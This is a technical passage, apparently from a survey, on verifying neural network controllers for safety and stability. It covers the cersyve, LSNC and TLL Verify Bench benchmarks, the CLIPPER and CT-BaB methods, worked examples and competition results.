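*Closing the Loop*, published in September 2026, presents CLIPPER, a tool that joins the controller and plant at all time steps into one calculation instead of redrawing the set at every step. CLIPPER carries linear bounds through this calculation, so the bounds on a late state still depend on the starting state. When the bounds are too loose, it can cut the starting box, the range of a state at some intermediate time, or the range of a neuron. On two benchmarks, allowing cuts at intermediate times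 made the final enclosures 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cutting only the starting box.

The experiments used 12 instances from the 2025 suite, with the continuous motion replaced by discrete steps. CLIPPER handled ten of them, proving six of the eight properties that hold and computing reachable sets for the four that don't. By the same measure, CORA handled eight and immrax seven. No tool solved the quadrotor or the docking problem, although CORA and CROWN-Reach had proved the quadrotor's property in continuous time. Using discrete steps also changed whether some properties hold. Sampling indicated that TORA's reach property fails for both controllers in discrete time, even though all four tools in the competition had proved it for the continuous plant.

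CLIPPER can split neurons, but it never did on these problems. On a benchmark with a simple car model, only seven of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass. Most of the looseness came from the plant. The car's starting set is at most 0.05 wide in any direction, so the network is almost linear over the states the car visits, as in a small perturbation ball. The suite is therefore a good test of how well tools follow a plant, but a weak test of how well they bound a network over a wide domain.

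The braking system is harder for CLIPPER, which settled 1,116 of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. The other 2,752 are still undecided.

### Beyond the starting set and the horizon

CORA proves that, from every state in the starting set, the controller brings the quadrotor's altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. No property of the network alone could establish this. The starting set fixes every angle at zero, so the proof doesn't apply to a quadrotor that starts with a tilt of one degree. It also doesn't cover what happens after five seconds. Many such proofs from scattered starting sets would still leave gaps between the sets, much as test points do.

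A bounded-time proof can extend to unlimited time if every trajectory ends inside the starting set and stays safe on the way, because the proof can then be repeated. The competition's properties don't require this. CartPole comes closest, since its target lies inside the starting ranges for three of the four variables, but the property doesn't constrain the fourth, the cart's velocity.

Cai and colleagues achieved something similar for the taxiing aircraft. They started from every position within 10 metres of the centre line and every heading within 10 degrees of it, about 30% of the state space. After 26 seconds their enclosure stopped changing, covering 240 of the 16,384 cells. No step leads out of those cells, so the aircraft stays near the centre line from then on, at least when generated images replace those from a real camera.

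## How does the cersyve benchmark ask about every state?

The input set of every cersyve instance is a box that covers the whole state space, and the networks include the plant's motion. Yang and colleagues proposed the benchmark because they thought image benchmarks and ACAS Xu cover too few of the possible inputs. They also objected that these benchmarks verify a single network on its own, while a safety proof has to include the controller and the plant.

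### Two conditions and a proof by induction

A safety certificate $V$ defines a set of certified states, like the set $S$ for the pendulum. Here, that set contains every state with $V(x) \le 0$. A second function $h$ defines the constraint, and a state is acceptable if $h(x) \le 0$. For a pendulum that must stay within one radian of upright, $h$ would be $|\theta| - 1$.

Yang and colleagues require two conditions for every state $x$ in the box $X$. The next state under the controller $\pi$ is $f_\pi(x)$.

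$$V(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) \le 0 \qquad \text{(constraint satisfaction)}$$

$$V(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; V(f_\pi(x)) \le 0 \qquad \text{(forward invariance)}$$

Forward invariance and constraint satisfaction together imply safety for unlimited time, by the same induction as for the pendulum. If $V(x_0) \le 0$, forward invariance implies $V(x_t) \le 0$ at every step $t$, and constraint satisfaction then implies $h(x_t) \le 0$.

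The induction also works only if every $x_t$ lies in the box, because the two conditions apply only there. Suppose the box is $[-3, 3]$, the constraint is $|x| \le 5$, the state doubles at every step, and $V$ is −1 everywhere. Both conditions hold throughout the box, but a system that starts at 1 moves to 2, then 4, then 8, which breaks the constraint. Yang and colleagues implicitly assume that the next state always belongs to the state space. Their queries don't check this assumption, which can fail when the box is bounded. A third condition, that the next state lies in the box whenever $V(x) \le 0$, would rule out this failure.

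### A certificate on a line

A system with one state variable is enough to show what the verifier does. Let the domain be $[-3, 3]$ and the constraint $|x| \le 2$, so that $h(x) = |x| - 2$. The controller and plant together take the state from $x$ to $0.5x$. The certificate is $V(x) = |x| - 1$, so the certified set is $[-1, 1]$.

Both conditions hold. If $V(x) \le 0$, then $|x| \le 1$, so $h(x)$ is at most −1. The certificate's value at the next state is $0.5|x| - 1$, which is at most −0.5.

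A verifier can reach the same result by branch and bound. For forward invariance, it searches for a state with $|x| - 1 \le 0$ and $0.5|x| - 1 \ge 0$. Three pieces of the domain are enough:

- Between −3 and −1.5, the first number is at least 0.5, so no state there is in the certified set.
- Between 1.5 and 3, the same argument applies.
- Between −1.5 and 1.5, the second number is at most −0.25, so the next state is always in the certified set.

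The answer is unsat, and the property holds. The outer pieces need no information about the plant. A certificate must meet the conditions only where $V(x) \le 0$, so a query over every state can still leave many states unconstrained. The difficult states usually lie near the edge of the certified set, where both numbers are close to zero and the bounds must be tight.

Now let the next state be $-1.2x$. At $x = 1$ the certificate's value is 0, so the state is in the certified set. The next state is −1.2, where the value is 0.2, so the verifier returns sat with $x = 1$ as a counterexample. This time the certificate is faulty and the system is also unsafe. From 1 the system moves to −1.2, 1.44, −1.73 and 2.07, which breaks the constraint at the fourth step. Every start except 0 eventually breaks the constraint.

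The queries are slightly stricter than the conditions. A counterexample to constraint satisfaction needs $h(x) > 0$, but standard solvers for these problems can't handle strict inequalities, so Yang and colleagues search for $h(x) \ge 0$ instead. If the next state is $0.5x$, the certificate $|x| - 2$ is valid and covers every safe state. But $V$ and $h$ are 0 at $x = 2$, so the query returns sat and the certificate fails. The certificate $|x| - 1.99$ passes.

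Yang and colleagues consider the problem minor, since shrinking the certified set slightly usually avoids it. Shrinking doesn't help, however, if the next state is $-x$. The system then alternates between two points, so any interval $[-c, c]$ is invariant, but each endpoint maps onto the other and the query is sat for every $c$. Rounding errors would make such cases unreliable even with a strict inequality.

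### One network, one box, two inequalities

A standard query concerns one network, but forward invariance involves a certificate, a controller and a plant. It is also an implication, not a simple bound. Yang and colleagues join the pieces as follows:

1. The network receives the state $x$ and passes it to a copy of the certificate, which gives the first output, $y_1 = V(x)$.
2. It also passes $x$ to the controller, which computes the action.
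3. The plant model takes the state and the action and computes the change in the state over one step. Adding this change to $x$ gives the next state.
4. A second copy of the certificate evaluates the next state, which gives the second output, $y_2 = V(f_\pi(x))$.

The query is then to find an $x$ in the box with $y_1 \le 0$ and $y_2 \ge 0$. For constraint satisfaction, the query is the same but the second output is $h(x)$, so the network needs neither the controller nor the plant. In both cases, the ONNX file holds the joined network, and the VNN-LIB file holds the upper and lower limits on each state variable and the two output inequalities. A competition tool doesn't have to treat a plant differently from the rest of the network.

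A single query could also cover both conditions if the second output were the larger of $h(x)$ and $V(f_\pi(x))$. A ReLU network can compute this maximum exactly, because $\max(a, b) = a + \max(0, b - a)$.

The certificate and the plant model are small networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. A joined network for forward invariance contains two copies of the certificate and one plant model, so it has 192 ReLU neurons, plus a few that keep the controller's action within its limits. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons. The two copies of the certificate make the query harder than would be expected from the neuron count, because a verifier that bounds them separately does not account for how their outputs depend on the same state.

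### A certificate that marks nothing as safe

The constant function $V = 1$ satisfies both conditions for any plant and any controller. Both begin with "if $V(x) \le 0$", which is never true for this function, so no state can violate them. A verifier proves this certificate at once because the first output is always 1. The proof guarantees nothing, though, because the certified set is empty.

Yang and colleagues therefore report how large each certified set is. They call their measure the true feasible rate:

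$$\text{TFR} = \frac{\text{states in the certified set}}{\text{states from which the controller stays safe}}$$

They estimate it by sampling states at random and simulating 100 steps from each. If no simulated state breaks the constraint, they count the starting state as safe. In the example with the next state $0.5x$, the controller is safe from every start in $[-2, 2]$ and the certified set is $[-1, 1]$, so the rate is 0.5. For $V = 1$, the rate is 0. The estimated rate tends to be slightly too low for a valid certificate, because a starting state still counts as safe if the system first breaks the constraint at step 150.

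Empty certificates occur in practice because raising $V$ during training is an easy way to remove a counterexample. A state with a positive value no longer has to meet any condition. When Yang and colleagues trained certificates without a countermeasure, the one for a robot arm passed verification with a rate of 0.000, and its certified set had shrunk to nothing. The one for a cart-pole passed with 0.014. The robot arm's empty certificate took 3,500 training iterations and a useful one took 25,200, so judging the training by proofs alone would have favored the empty one.

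The countermeasure uses entering states, which are states outside the certified set that meet the constraint and whose next state is in the set. Adding an entering state to the set keeps the set valid. With $V(x) = |x| - 1$ and the next state $0.5x$, the point 1.5 is an entering state because it moves to 0.75. Training therefore pushes $V$ down at entering states, with a small safety margin. This raised the rate from 0.014 to 0.404 on the cart-pole, from 0.180 to 0.594 on a point-mass task, and from 0 to 0.403 on the robot arm. An older method, which pushes $V$ down at random states, did just as well on the robot arm (0.405) but needed three times as many iterations.

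The competition files don't set a minimum size for the certified set. The tools can't exploit this, because they can't change the certificate. But an unsat verdict alone doesn't show whether an instance was hard or trivial, and Ladner and colleagues list no rates for the networks. A proposer could guard against trivial instances by adding a query that checks whether $V(x) \le 0$ for every state in some region around the target. In the one-variable example, $V(x) = |x| - 1$ meets this requirement on $[-0.5, 0.5]$, while $V = 1$ fails it.

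### The nine tasks

The full collection, Cersyve-9, has nine control tasks. The table shows the results for the finished certificates, and its last column gives the time an exact solver took for the final proof on an eight-core processor.

| Task | State variables | Constraint | True feasible rate | Proof time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | Position within limits | 0.940 | 0.5 |
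| Pendulum | 2 | Angle within limits | 0.962 | 3.9 |
| Unicycle | 3 | Avoid a round obstacle | 0.911 | 11.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | Sideways position and heading within limits | 0.750 | 1.4 |
| Quadrotor | 4 | Height and roll angle within limits | 0.906 | 2.9 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Cart position and pole angle within limits | 0.404 | 171.5 |
| Point mass | 4 | Avoid a round obstacle | 0.594 | 48.2 |
| Robot dog | 5 | Avoid a round obstacle | 0.872 | 311.9 |
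| Robot arm | 6 | Keep clear of a wall | 0.403 | 5.5 |

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of proof time. The robot arm has the most state variables, but its proof took only 5.5 seconds, much less than the cart-pole's. The robot arm, the double integrator and the lane-keeping car have linear dynamics, and these three tasks include the two fastest proofs. A linear plant adds no neurons to the joined network. For each of the other six tasks, Yang and colleagues trained a network to imitate the plant, and the added neurons make verification harder.

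The quadrotor is a simplified model that moves in a vertical plane. Its four state variables are height, roll angle and their rates of change, and it omits sideways motion.

In eight of the nine tasks, the controller is a linear formula with limits on the action, and the neural networks are the certificate and, in most cases, the plant model. Only the robot dog has a neural controller, which He and colleagues (2024) trained for a real machine. Even there, Yang and colleagues trained one network to imitate the controller and the dog's body together, so the controller never appears as a separate network. Adding a ReLU controller would make little difference to a verifier, because it would only add a few more layers. But cersyve doesn't show how well the tools would handle those layers, and engineers usually want to verify controllers.

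The robot dog does show why a proof is useful. In earlier work, He and colleagues trained a certificate without verifying it and used it on the real dog as a safety filter, which overrides the usual controller when the certificate gives a warning. Yang and colleagues examined a simulated run that ends with the dog too close to an obstacle. The unverified certificate is negative at the start, marking that state as safe, and turns positive only later in the run. The verified certificate is positive throughout.

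### How the certificates are trained

The starting point is a value function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a method for working out which states are safe. The value of a state is the worst constraint value that the system will ever meet from there:

$$V^\pi(x) = \max_t\, h(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

If the value function is at most 0 at a state, the system stays safe forever from that state, so the exact value function is a perfect certificate. When the next state is $0.5x$, the worst moment is always the start, so the value function is $|x| - 2$. For most systems no formula exists, and the traditional method computes the values on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

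Yang and colleagues train a network to approximate the value function and then correct it, in three stages.

**Pre-training** relies on a relation between neighbouring values. The worst value from $x$ is either the value now or the worst value from the next state, so $V(x) = \max\{h(x), V(f_\pi(x))\}$. Training directly on this equation often fails to converge, so they use a discounted version:

$$V(x) = 0.1\,h(x) + 0.9\,\max\{h(x), V(f_\pi(x))\}.$$

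The discount makes training stable, but it gives less weight to violations in the distant future, so the certified set comes out too large. Suppose the next state is $1.05x$ and the constraint is still $|x| \le 2$. Every nonzero state grows until it breaks the constraint, so only 0 is safe. The discounted equation has the approximate solution $V(x) = 1.82|x| - 2$, which marks states with $|x|$ up to about 1.1 as safe. But a system that starts at 1.1 breaks the constraint after 13 steps. A pre-trained certificate can therefore be wrong even if the network fits the equation perfectly, and fitting errors add to the problem.

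**Adversarial training** searches for violating states and retrains the network on them. Violations tend to lie along the edge of the certified set, where ordinary gradient search gets stuck because the gradient points out of the set and the search can take only tiny steps. Yang and colleagues redirect the search along the edge. On the cart-pole, this cut training from 62,600 iterations to 2,400. On the robot arm, the ordinary search had not produced a valid certificate after 100,000 iterations.

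**Verification-guided training** begins once the search has found no violations for a number of iterations. An exact solver either proves that both conditions hold or returns a counterexample, which goes into the training data. Yang and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming, which represents each neuron that may switch with a binary variable.

The method also makes the networks easier to verify. During pre-training, Yang and colleagues add a little noise to each state and penalise every neuron that is on for one version of the state and off for the other. The trained networks have four to five times fewer linear regions than ordinary ones, and the effect on proof time can be far larger. For the unicycle, the proof took 2,598 seconds without the penalty and 11.6 with it. For the quadrotor, training without it exceeded the limit of two hours, while with it the final proof took 2.9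 seconds. (Simple weight decay, a standard way to keep a network's weights small, did even better on three tasks, including the cart-pole.)

The finished cersyve certificates come from a process designed to make them easy to verify. This is good engineering when a proof is needed, but a verifier that does well on these certificates may struggle with one from an ordinary training run.

### Nine tasks, but 12 instances

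Kaulen and colleagues describe cersyve in their report on the 2025 competition, and Ladner and colleagues reprint the description for 2026. The proposers say they provide two networks for each of the nine tasks, one with a pre-trained certificate and the other with a fine-tuned one. That would make 18 networks, but the 2026 statistics list 12 networks, 12 instances and only three specifications.

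The verdicts probably explain both numbers, because they repeat the pattern sat, sat, unsat, unsat three times. The competition most likely uses three tasks with four networks each. Two of the four would contain the pre-trained certificate, joined once for constraint satisfaction and once for forward invariance, and the other two would contain the fine-tuned certificate. The output inequalities are the same in every query, so specifications differ only in the box, and each of the three tasks would need its own box.

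The running times also fit this explanation. In each group of four, every tool that proved both unsat instances took longer on the second. A forward invariance network should take longer to verify because it contains the plant and an extra copy of the certificate.

Six tasks with two networks each would also give 12 and would match the description better, but pairs of tasks would then have to share boxes despite having different variables and limits. Ladner and colleagues don't name the tasks behind the instances, so the three-task explanation remains an inference. If it is right, the competition omits two-thirds of the collection.

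### What the tools achieved in 2026

Three of the 12 tools with a result on cersyve solved every instance.

| Tool | Proofs (of 6) | Counterexamples (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 6 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | 6 | 6 |
| CORA | 5 | 6 |
| PyRAT | 5 | 6 |
| ACT | 3 | 6 |
| n2v | 0 | 6 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 6 |
| NNV | 1 | 4 |
| nnenum | 0 | 3 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 |

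nnenum also gave one wrong answer, and Agate gave six. Agate's developer reports a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

The six sat instances are very easy. α,β-CROWN needed about a fifth of a second for each, and nine tools found all six counterexamples. Even SobolBox, which relies on sampling, matched the best verifiers on these instances, so a tool that can't prove anything can solve half the benchmark.

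This is a missed opportunity, because Yang and colleagues' experiments produced much harder cases. Certificates have many violations after pre-training but very few late in training. The robot arm's 14 failed attempts, for example, would test whether a tool can find a rare bad state in a large domain, but the competition includes only certificates from the beginning and end of training.

The six proofs separate the tools better. The table gives the times in seconds, with the instances numbered from 1 to 12.

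| Instance | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 11.3 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 12.1 | 7.4 | 17.4 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 11.6 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 54.6 | 59.4 |
| 11 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 11.7 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 10.6 | 87.3 | no proof | no proof |

PyRAT was the fastest tool on instances 3 and 7 and the second fastest on 11, behind α,β-CROWN. On instance 8 it was 28 times slower than α,β-CROWN, and on instance 12 it found no proof. If the even-numbered instances are the forward invariance queries, then the plant and the second copy of the certificate account for the differences between the tools. The competition gives no credit for speed, so the differences in speed don't affect the scores of the three tools that solved every instance.

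SuperSimple proved none of the six instances, so a single pass of linear bounds over the whole box is not enough even for networks this small. This supports the proposers' view that whole-domain problems need methods that local ones often don't. The results give less support to their reason for choosing mixed-integer programming, which was that they expected more advanced methods, designed for image classifiers, to do worse on small networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which rely heavily on such methods, proved every instance in under 11 seconds. However, both tools can also use mixed-integer programming and both ran with a GPU, so the comparison isn't clean.

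### Where cersyve falls short

Cersyve achieves its proposers' goal. Its input set is the whole box, and a proof covers the closed loop for unlimited time as long as the system can't leave the box. No other benchmark discussed so far has both properties. Most of its weaknesses concern scale.

The cersyve tasks have at most six state variables, so a fast verifier can split every axis into several pieces and check each resulting box. We can therefore learn little from good cersyve scores about how verifiers perform when there are too many boxes to check.

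The benchmark also has too few instances. With six proofs, one more or one fewer changes a tool's score by more than eight points, and a tool's settings may matter as much as its method. The time limits add up to about 0.3 hours, or roughly 90 seconds per instance, although the rules allow six hours. Using all nine tasks, with two certificates and two conditions each, would give 36 instances, and each could have ten minutes within that limit.

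For the six tasks with nonlinear dynamics, a proof applies to a network trained to imitate the plant, and the real pendulum, for example, may behave slightly differently. Four tasks have a nonlinear constraint, which Yang and colleagues also approximate with a network, so the edge of an obstacle is slightly misplaced too. They argue that this doesn't affect the benchmark, because one can treat the approximate system as the system to verify. That is reasonable for comparing verifiers, but an engineer who wants to rely on the result would need more, and they agree that real applications would have to account for the error.

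The benchmark could include harder instances of its existing tasks. Yang and colleagues trained certificates without the penalty on switching neurons, and the exact solver needed 43 minutes for the unicycle and 20 minutes for the point mass. Those certificates are valid, so the correct verdict is known. They also have the same boxes and the same number of neurons as the easy ones.

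## What do the other benchmarks with large input domains test?

Cersyve tests safety. LSNC and LSNC-ReLU, two VNN-COMP benchmarks from the α,β-CROWN team, test stability, meaning whether a neural controller brings a small drone to a hover and keeps it there, but each of their instances covers only a random piece of the state space. TLL Verify Bench covers its whole input domain, but its networks are random and don't control anything.

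### A Lyapunov function for the pendulum

A stability proof needs a Lyapunov function $V$. Yang, Dai and colleagues, a different team from cersyve's, require three things of it on a set $S$ around the target state $x^*$:

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne x^*, \qquad V(x') \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x).$$

Here $x'$ is the next state and $\kappa$ is a small positive constant, so $V$ shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step. If the system never leaves $S$, $V$ tends to zero and the state tends to the target.

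For the pendulum with the hand-made controller, $V = \max(|\theta|,\ 1.25\,|v|)$ works, with $v = \theta + 0.5\,\omega$ as before. It is zero only when the pendulum is upright and still. On the slanted set where $\theta$ and $v$ both lie between −1 and 1, one step gives

$$|\theta'| \le 0.9\,|\theta| + 0.1\,|v| \le 0.98\,V, \qquad 1.25\,|v'| \le 1.125\,|v| + 0.073\,|\theta| \le 0.973\,V.$$

So $V$ falls by at least 2% per step and halves within 35 steps, or 1.75 seconds. The earlier invariance argument showed only that the pendulum stays within one radian of upright, and this one shows that it also comes to rest there.

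Three terms are easy to confuse:

- The **region of interest** is the box $B$ that someone fixes beforehand, here the rectangle of angles and speeds.
- A **sublevel set** contains every state where $V$ is below some threshold $\rho$.
- The **region of attraction** is the largest invariant set from which the system really does converge. Usually nobody knows it exactly, and a proof certifies some part of it.

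Yang, Dai and colleagues certify the part of a sublevel set that lies inside the box. For the pendulum with $\rho = 1.25$, this part is the slanted set, apart from its edges at $v = \pm 1$. The full sublevel set extends beyond the box on both sides.

### One query for the whole box

Since verifiers accept only boxes as input sets, earlier methods proved that $V$ decreases throughout the box, then took the largest sublevel set that fits inside it. This fails on the pendulum because, at an angle of 1 and a speed of 4, the motor is too weak and $V$ rises from 3.75 to 3.80. Even if $V$ did decrease everywhere in the box, the largest sublevel set inside it would be $V < 1$, which keeps $v$ within 0.8 of zero and leaves out a fifth of the slanted set.

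Yang, Dai and colleagues replace both steps with one condition on every state $x$ in $B$:

$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big(V(x') \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \ \text{ and } \ x' \in B\big).$$

States outside the sublevel set pass automatically. For states inside it, $V$ must decrease and the next state must lie inside the box, which cersyve does not check. Repeated verifier runs narrow down the largest threshold $\rho$ that works by bisection.

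The change mattered most for a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane, which has six state variables. The controller and $V$ are trained together on counterexamples from a gradient search, and the verifier is run only afterwards. The search could always find another violation under the older requirement, but it eventually found none under the new one, and α,β-CROWN then completed the proof in 1.1 hours.

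In a harder version, the quadrotor's controller receives lidar distances instead of the full state, and a second network estimates the state from them. The proof covers four state variables and four estimation errors, and it took 8.9 hours. Yang, Dai and colleagues describe it as the first formal proof of stability for a neural quadrotor controller that doesn't receive the full state.

They also found a mistake in earlier work. Wu and colleagues (2023) meant to certify a six-variable model of a vertical take-off aircraft (PVTOL) on a box from −1 to 1, excluding a small core where every coordinate is within 0.1 of zero. That core is a millionth of the box. Their code instead excluded every state where *any* coordinate is within 0.1 of zero, which is $1 - 0.9^6$, or 47% of the box. This left out every state in which the aircraft is nearly level. Wu's team fixed the code but could not finish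 training with the corrected version. A correct unsat verdict would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in the input set.

### Training on bounds instead of points

Training on counterexamples can give a controller that is correct but hard to verify, because the training ignores how tight the verifier's bounds will be. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on the bounds themselves. Their method, CT-BaB, measures the violation at a state as

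$$g(x) = \min\big\{\rho - V(x),\ \ \max\big(0,\ V(x') - (1-\kappa)V(x)\big) + d(x')\big\},$$

where $d(x')$ is how far the next state lies outside the box, added up over the coordinates. The stability condition holds if $g$ is never positive. Linear bound propagation gives an upper bound on $g$ over a box, and this bound is differentiable, so ordinary gradient training can push it down. One bound over the whole region of interest would be far too loose, so CT-BaB splits the region as it trains:

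1. Divide the region into a grid of boxes, about 46,000 for the planar quadrotor.
2. Compute the upper bound on $g$ over each box and adjust the controller and $V$ to lower the positive ones.
3. After each pass, halve every box whose bound is still positive, along the axis that gives the lowest training loss.
4. When training converges, give the networks to α,β-CROWN for a full proof.

The planar quadrotor ended with 29 million boxes, and 95.6% of them needed no further splitting. The verifier processed another 154 million subproblems to finish the rest.

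CT-BaB draws random states and adds a penalty when too few of them fall inside the sublevel set. The penalty is meant to prevent an empty certified region, a problem that cersyve's training also had.

### How much of the box the proofs certify

Shi and colleagues compared the two methods, estimating the volume of each certified region by counting grid points. The units differ between systems, so volumes are comparable only within a row. The last column shows CT-BaB's volume divided by the volume of its region of interest.

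| System | State variables | Yang, Dai and colleagues: volume | Proof time | CT-BaB: volume | Proof time | CT-BaB: share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 239 | 33 s | 505 | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Path-following vehicle | 2 | 18.3 | 39 s | 20.8 | 3.0 s | 58% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | – | 1.35 | 2.7 s | 8% |
| PVTOL aircraft | 6 | – | – | 47.0 | 16 s | 0.9% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 3.29 | 1.1 h | 54.4 | 49 s | 1.0% |
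| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 h | 0.1% |

The query for the planar quadrotor covers every state in the box, but the proof guarantees convergence from only 1% of them. In the other 99%, $V$ is at least $\rho$ and the condition requires nothing. Because the box has six dimensions, a smaller box with 1% of its volume could still span 46% of each range. Similarly, CT-BaB's 164-fold gain in volume on the lidar quadrotor amounts to a region about 1.9 times as wide in each of eight directions.

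For the proof times in the table, Shi and colleagues started the verifier from the boxes from training instead of the uncut region. Without those boxes, the proof for the planar quadrotor took 144 seconds instead of 49, and the one for the lidar quadrotor wasn't finished after 12 hours. A competition tool receives only a network and a property, so the slower times better indicate how hard these proofs would be as benchmark instances.

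Training takes longer too. For the planar quadrotor, training and proof together took 1.5 hours with CT-BaB and 1.2 hours with the older method. CT-BaB was faster on the lidar version, taking 2.8 hours compared with 9.0 for the older method.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their work is limited to systems with few state variables. Later work, such as clipping and Hyperlyve, has mostly made stability proofs faster and has not yet extended them to neural controllers for systems with many more state variables.

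### Why the target is the hardest place

A system with one state variable shows why proofs get stuck near the target. Let the next state be $x' = 0.9x$ and let $V(x) = |x|$, so $V$ falls by 10% at every step. Suppose a verifier bounds $V(x')$ and $V(x)$ separately on a piece from $l$ to $u$. $V(x')$ is at most $0.9u$ and $V(x)$ is at least $l$, so the piece passes only if $0.9u$ is less than $l$, which means $u$ can be at most about 11% larger than $l$.

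Getting from 1 down to 0.1 therefore takes 22 pieces. Getting from 0.1 to 0.01 takes another 22, and so on without end. A piece that contains 0 never passes, however small it is.

Linear bounds avoid this if the verifier cuts exactly at 0. To the right of 0, $V(x') - V(x)$ is exactly $-0.1x$, so one piece is enough there. If the cut narrowly misses 0, $|x|$ still has a corner inside one of the pieces, which is a good reason to favour cuts at the target, as Yang, Dai and colleagues do.

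Cutting at 0 doesn't help for $V(x) = x^2$, and the quadrotors' Lyapunov functions are also quadratic. On a piece from 0 to $w$, the lowest straight line above $V(x') = 0.81x^2$ is $0.81wx$. A line below $x^2$ that reaches 0 at the target cannot slope upwards, so the upper bound on $V(x') - V(x)$ is positive everywhere except at the target. The verifier has to combine the two terms before bounding them, or the proof has to leave out a small core.

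Leaving out a core weakens the result. The proof shows that $V$ falls until the state enters the core, but it doesn't rule out the state leaving again at the next step. Engineers can sometimes rule this out with a separate argument, for example by approximating the system near the target with a linear one.

### LSNC: pieces sized to fit the time limit

*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes the original LSNC benchmark, which used the two quadrotor models of Yang, Dai and colleagues, with 20 instances each. The input set of each instance is a random box inside the region of interest. For the planar quadrotor, the box is 0.5 times as wide as the region in every dimension, and the time limit is 100 seconds. For the lidar version, the box is 0.3 times as wide, and the limit is 200 seconds. The proposers chose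 these widths to make the instances suitably difficult within the time limits.

Half the width in six dimensions leaves

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^6 = \tfrac{1}{64},$$

or 1.6% of the volume. For the lidar quadrotor, $0.3^8$ is about one part in 15,000.

The planar instances are harder than one would expect from the fraction 1/64. Each of the 20 boxes spans half the region's range in every dimension, so it must contain the region's centre, where the target is. Because the boxes all overlap there, together they cover less than 20/64 of the region. The lidar boxes use a factor of 0.3. If their positions are uniform, an interval of that length contains the midpoint of its range with probability 3/7. A lidar box therefore contains the target with probability $(3/7)^8$, or about 0.1%, so the lidar instances almost certainly avoid the hardest part of the problem.

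Proving that $V$ decreases on a sample of pieces doesn't prove stability, because convergence depends on every state that a trajectory might pass through. Suppose a verifier has shown in the one-variable example that $V$ decreases for every state between 0.5 and 1, but a fault in the controller sends every state below 0.5 to 3. A system that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.54 and then 0.486, with $V$ decreasing as proved, but the next step takes it to 3. One unproved piece can therefore invalidate the conclusion for starting states in all the others.

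The planar quadrotor benchmark could have covered the whole region. The 64 half-width boxes that meet at the centre fill it exactly, and at 100 seconds each they would take at most 1.8 hours, well within the competition's six-hour limit. A single instance with a long time limit might also have been enough, since the original proof took 1.1 hours. Covering the lidar version's whole region, however, would take 65,536 boxes and up to 152 days, because each axis needs four boxes of width 0.3.

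### LSNC-ReLU: rings instead of boxes

For the 2025 and 2026 competitions, the α,β-CROWN team replaced LSNC with LSNC-ReLU. According to Ladner and colleagues, the proposers trained the controller and Lyapunov function with CT-BaB and replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network that approximates them. The combined network has six inputs, only 275 parameters and no sines or cosines, which allows many more tools to read it. As with most of cersyve's tasks, a proof applies to the approximation, not the original equations.

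The 80 instances differ in their input regions, which are random rings of the form

$$c_1 < V(x) < c_2.$$

A ring is not a box, so it has to enter the query as a constraint on an output, as $V(x) \le 0$ does in cersyve. The input box must contain the ring.

Rings suit the problem better than random boxes. If $V$ shrinks by a fixed proportion throughout a ring, and the next state always stays in the region of interest, then every trajectory that starts in the ring must eventually reach a state with $V \le c_1$. A proof for a single box is less informative about the closed loop because a trajectory can leave the box. Adjacent rings could also cover a whole sublevel set except for its core, but the benchmark's rings are random, and its description doesn't guarantee that they leave no gaps.

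Every ring leaves out the target itself, because $V$ is 0 there and the ring requires $V > c_1$. How much of the surrounding neighbourhood it leaves out depends on $c_1$, and Ladner and colleagues don't give the values. Leaving out even a small neighbourhood could remove most of the difficulty, because the margin tends to zero near the target. If $V$ grows in proportion to the distance from the target, then in six dimensions a ring from $0.1\,c_2$ to $c_2$ would avoid that region while leaving out only a millionth of the sublevel set's volume.

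In 2026, the verifiers proved 68 instances and found counterexamples in the other 12. All 80 use the same network, so this $V$ cannot certify stability on any sublevel set that includes one of those 12 counterexamples. The rings may extend beyond the region the proposers trained the controller for. The 68 proofs are useful for comparing verifiers, but they don't establish that this controller is stable. The time limits add up to 0.6 hours, about 27 seconds per instance, which left plenty of time for larger regions.

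### TLL Verify Bench: a whole domain with nothing to control

TLL Verify Bench covers every point of the square $[-2, 2] \times [-2, 2]$. James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, proposed it to compare general verifiers with fast algorithms designed for one kind of network, the two-level lattice. This network computes several linear functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups of these functions, and returns the largest minimum. For example, $\max(\min(x, 1),\, -x)$ equals $|x|$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that.

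The 2026 edition had 32 networks, with one instance each and about ten minutes per instance. The networks have 17,000 to 67 million parameters, but many of the weights are zeros, because Ferlez had to rewrite the lattices as ordinary fully connected networks.

The linear functions and the groups are random. The property requires the network's single output to be above or below a threshold, and both the threshold and the direction are also random. The inputs are not the state of any machine, there is no plant, and the threshold has no meaning. A proof over the whole square does cover the entire input domain, but it has no engineering use.

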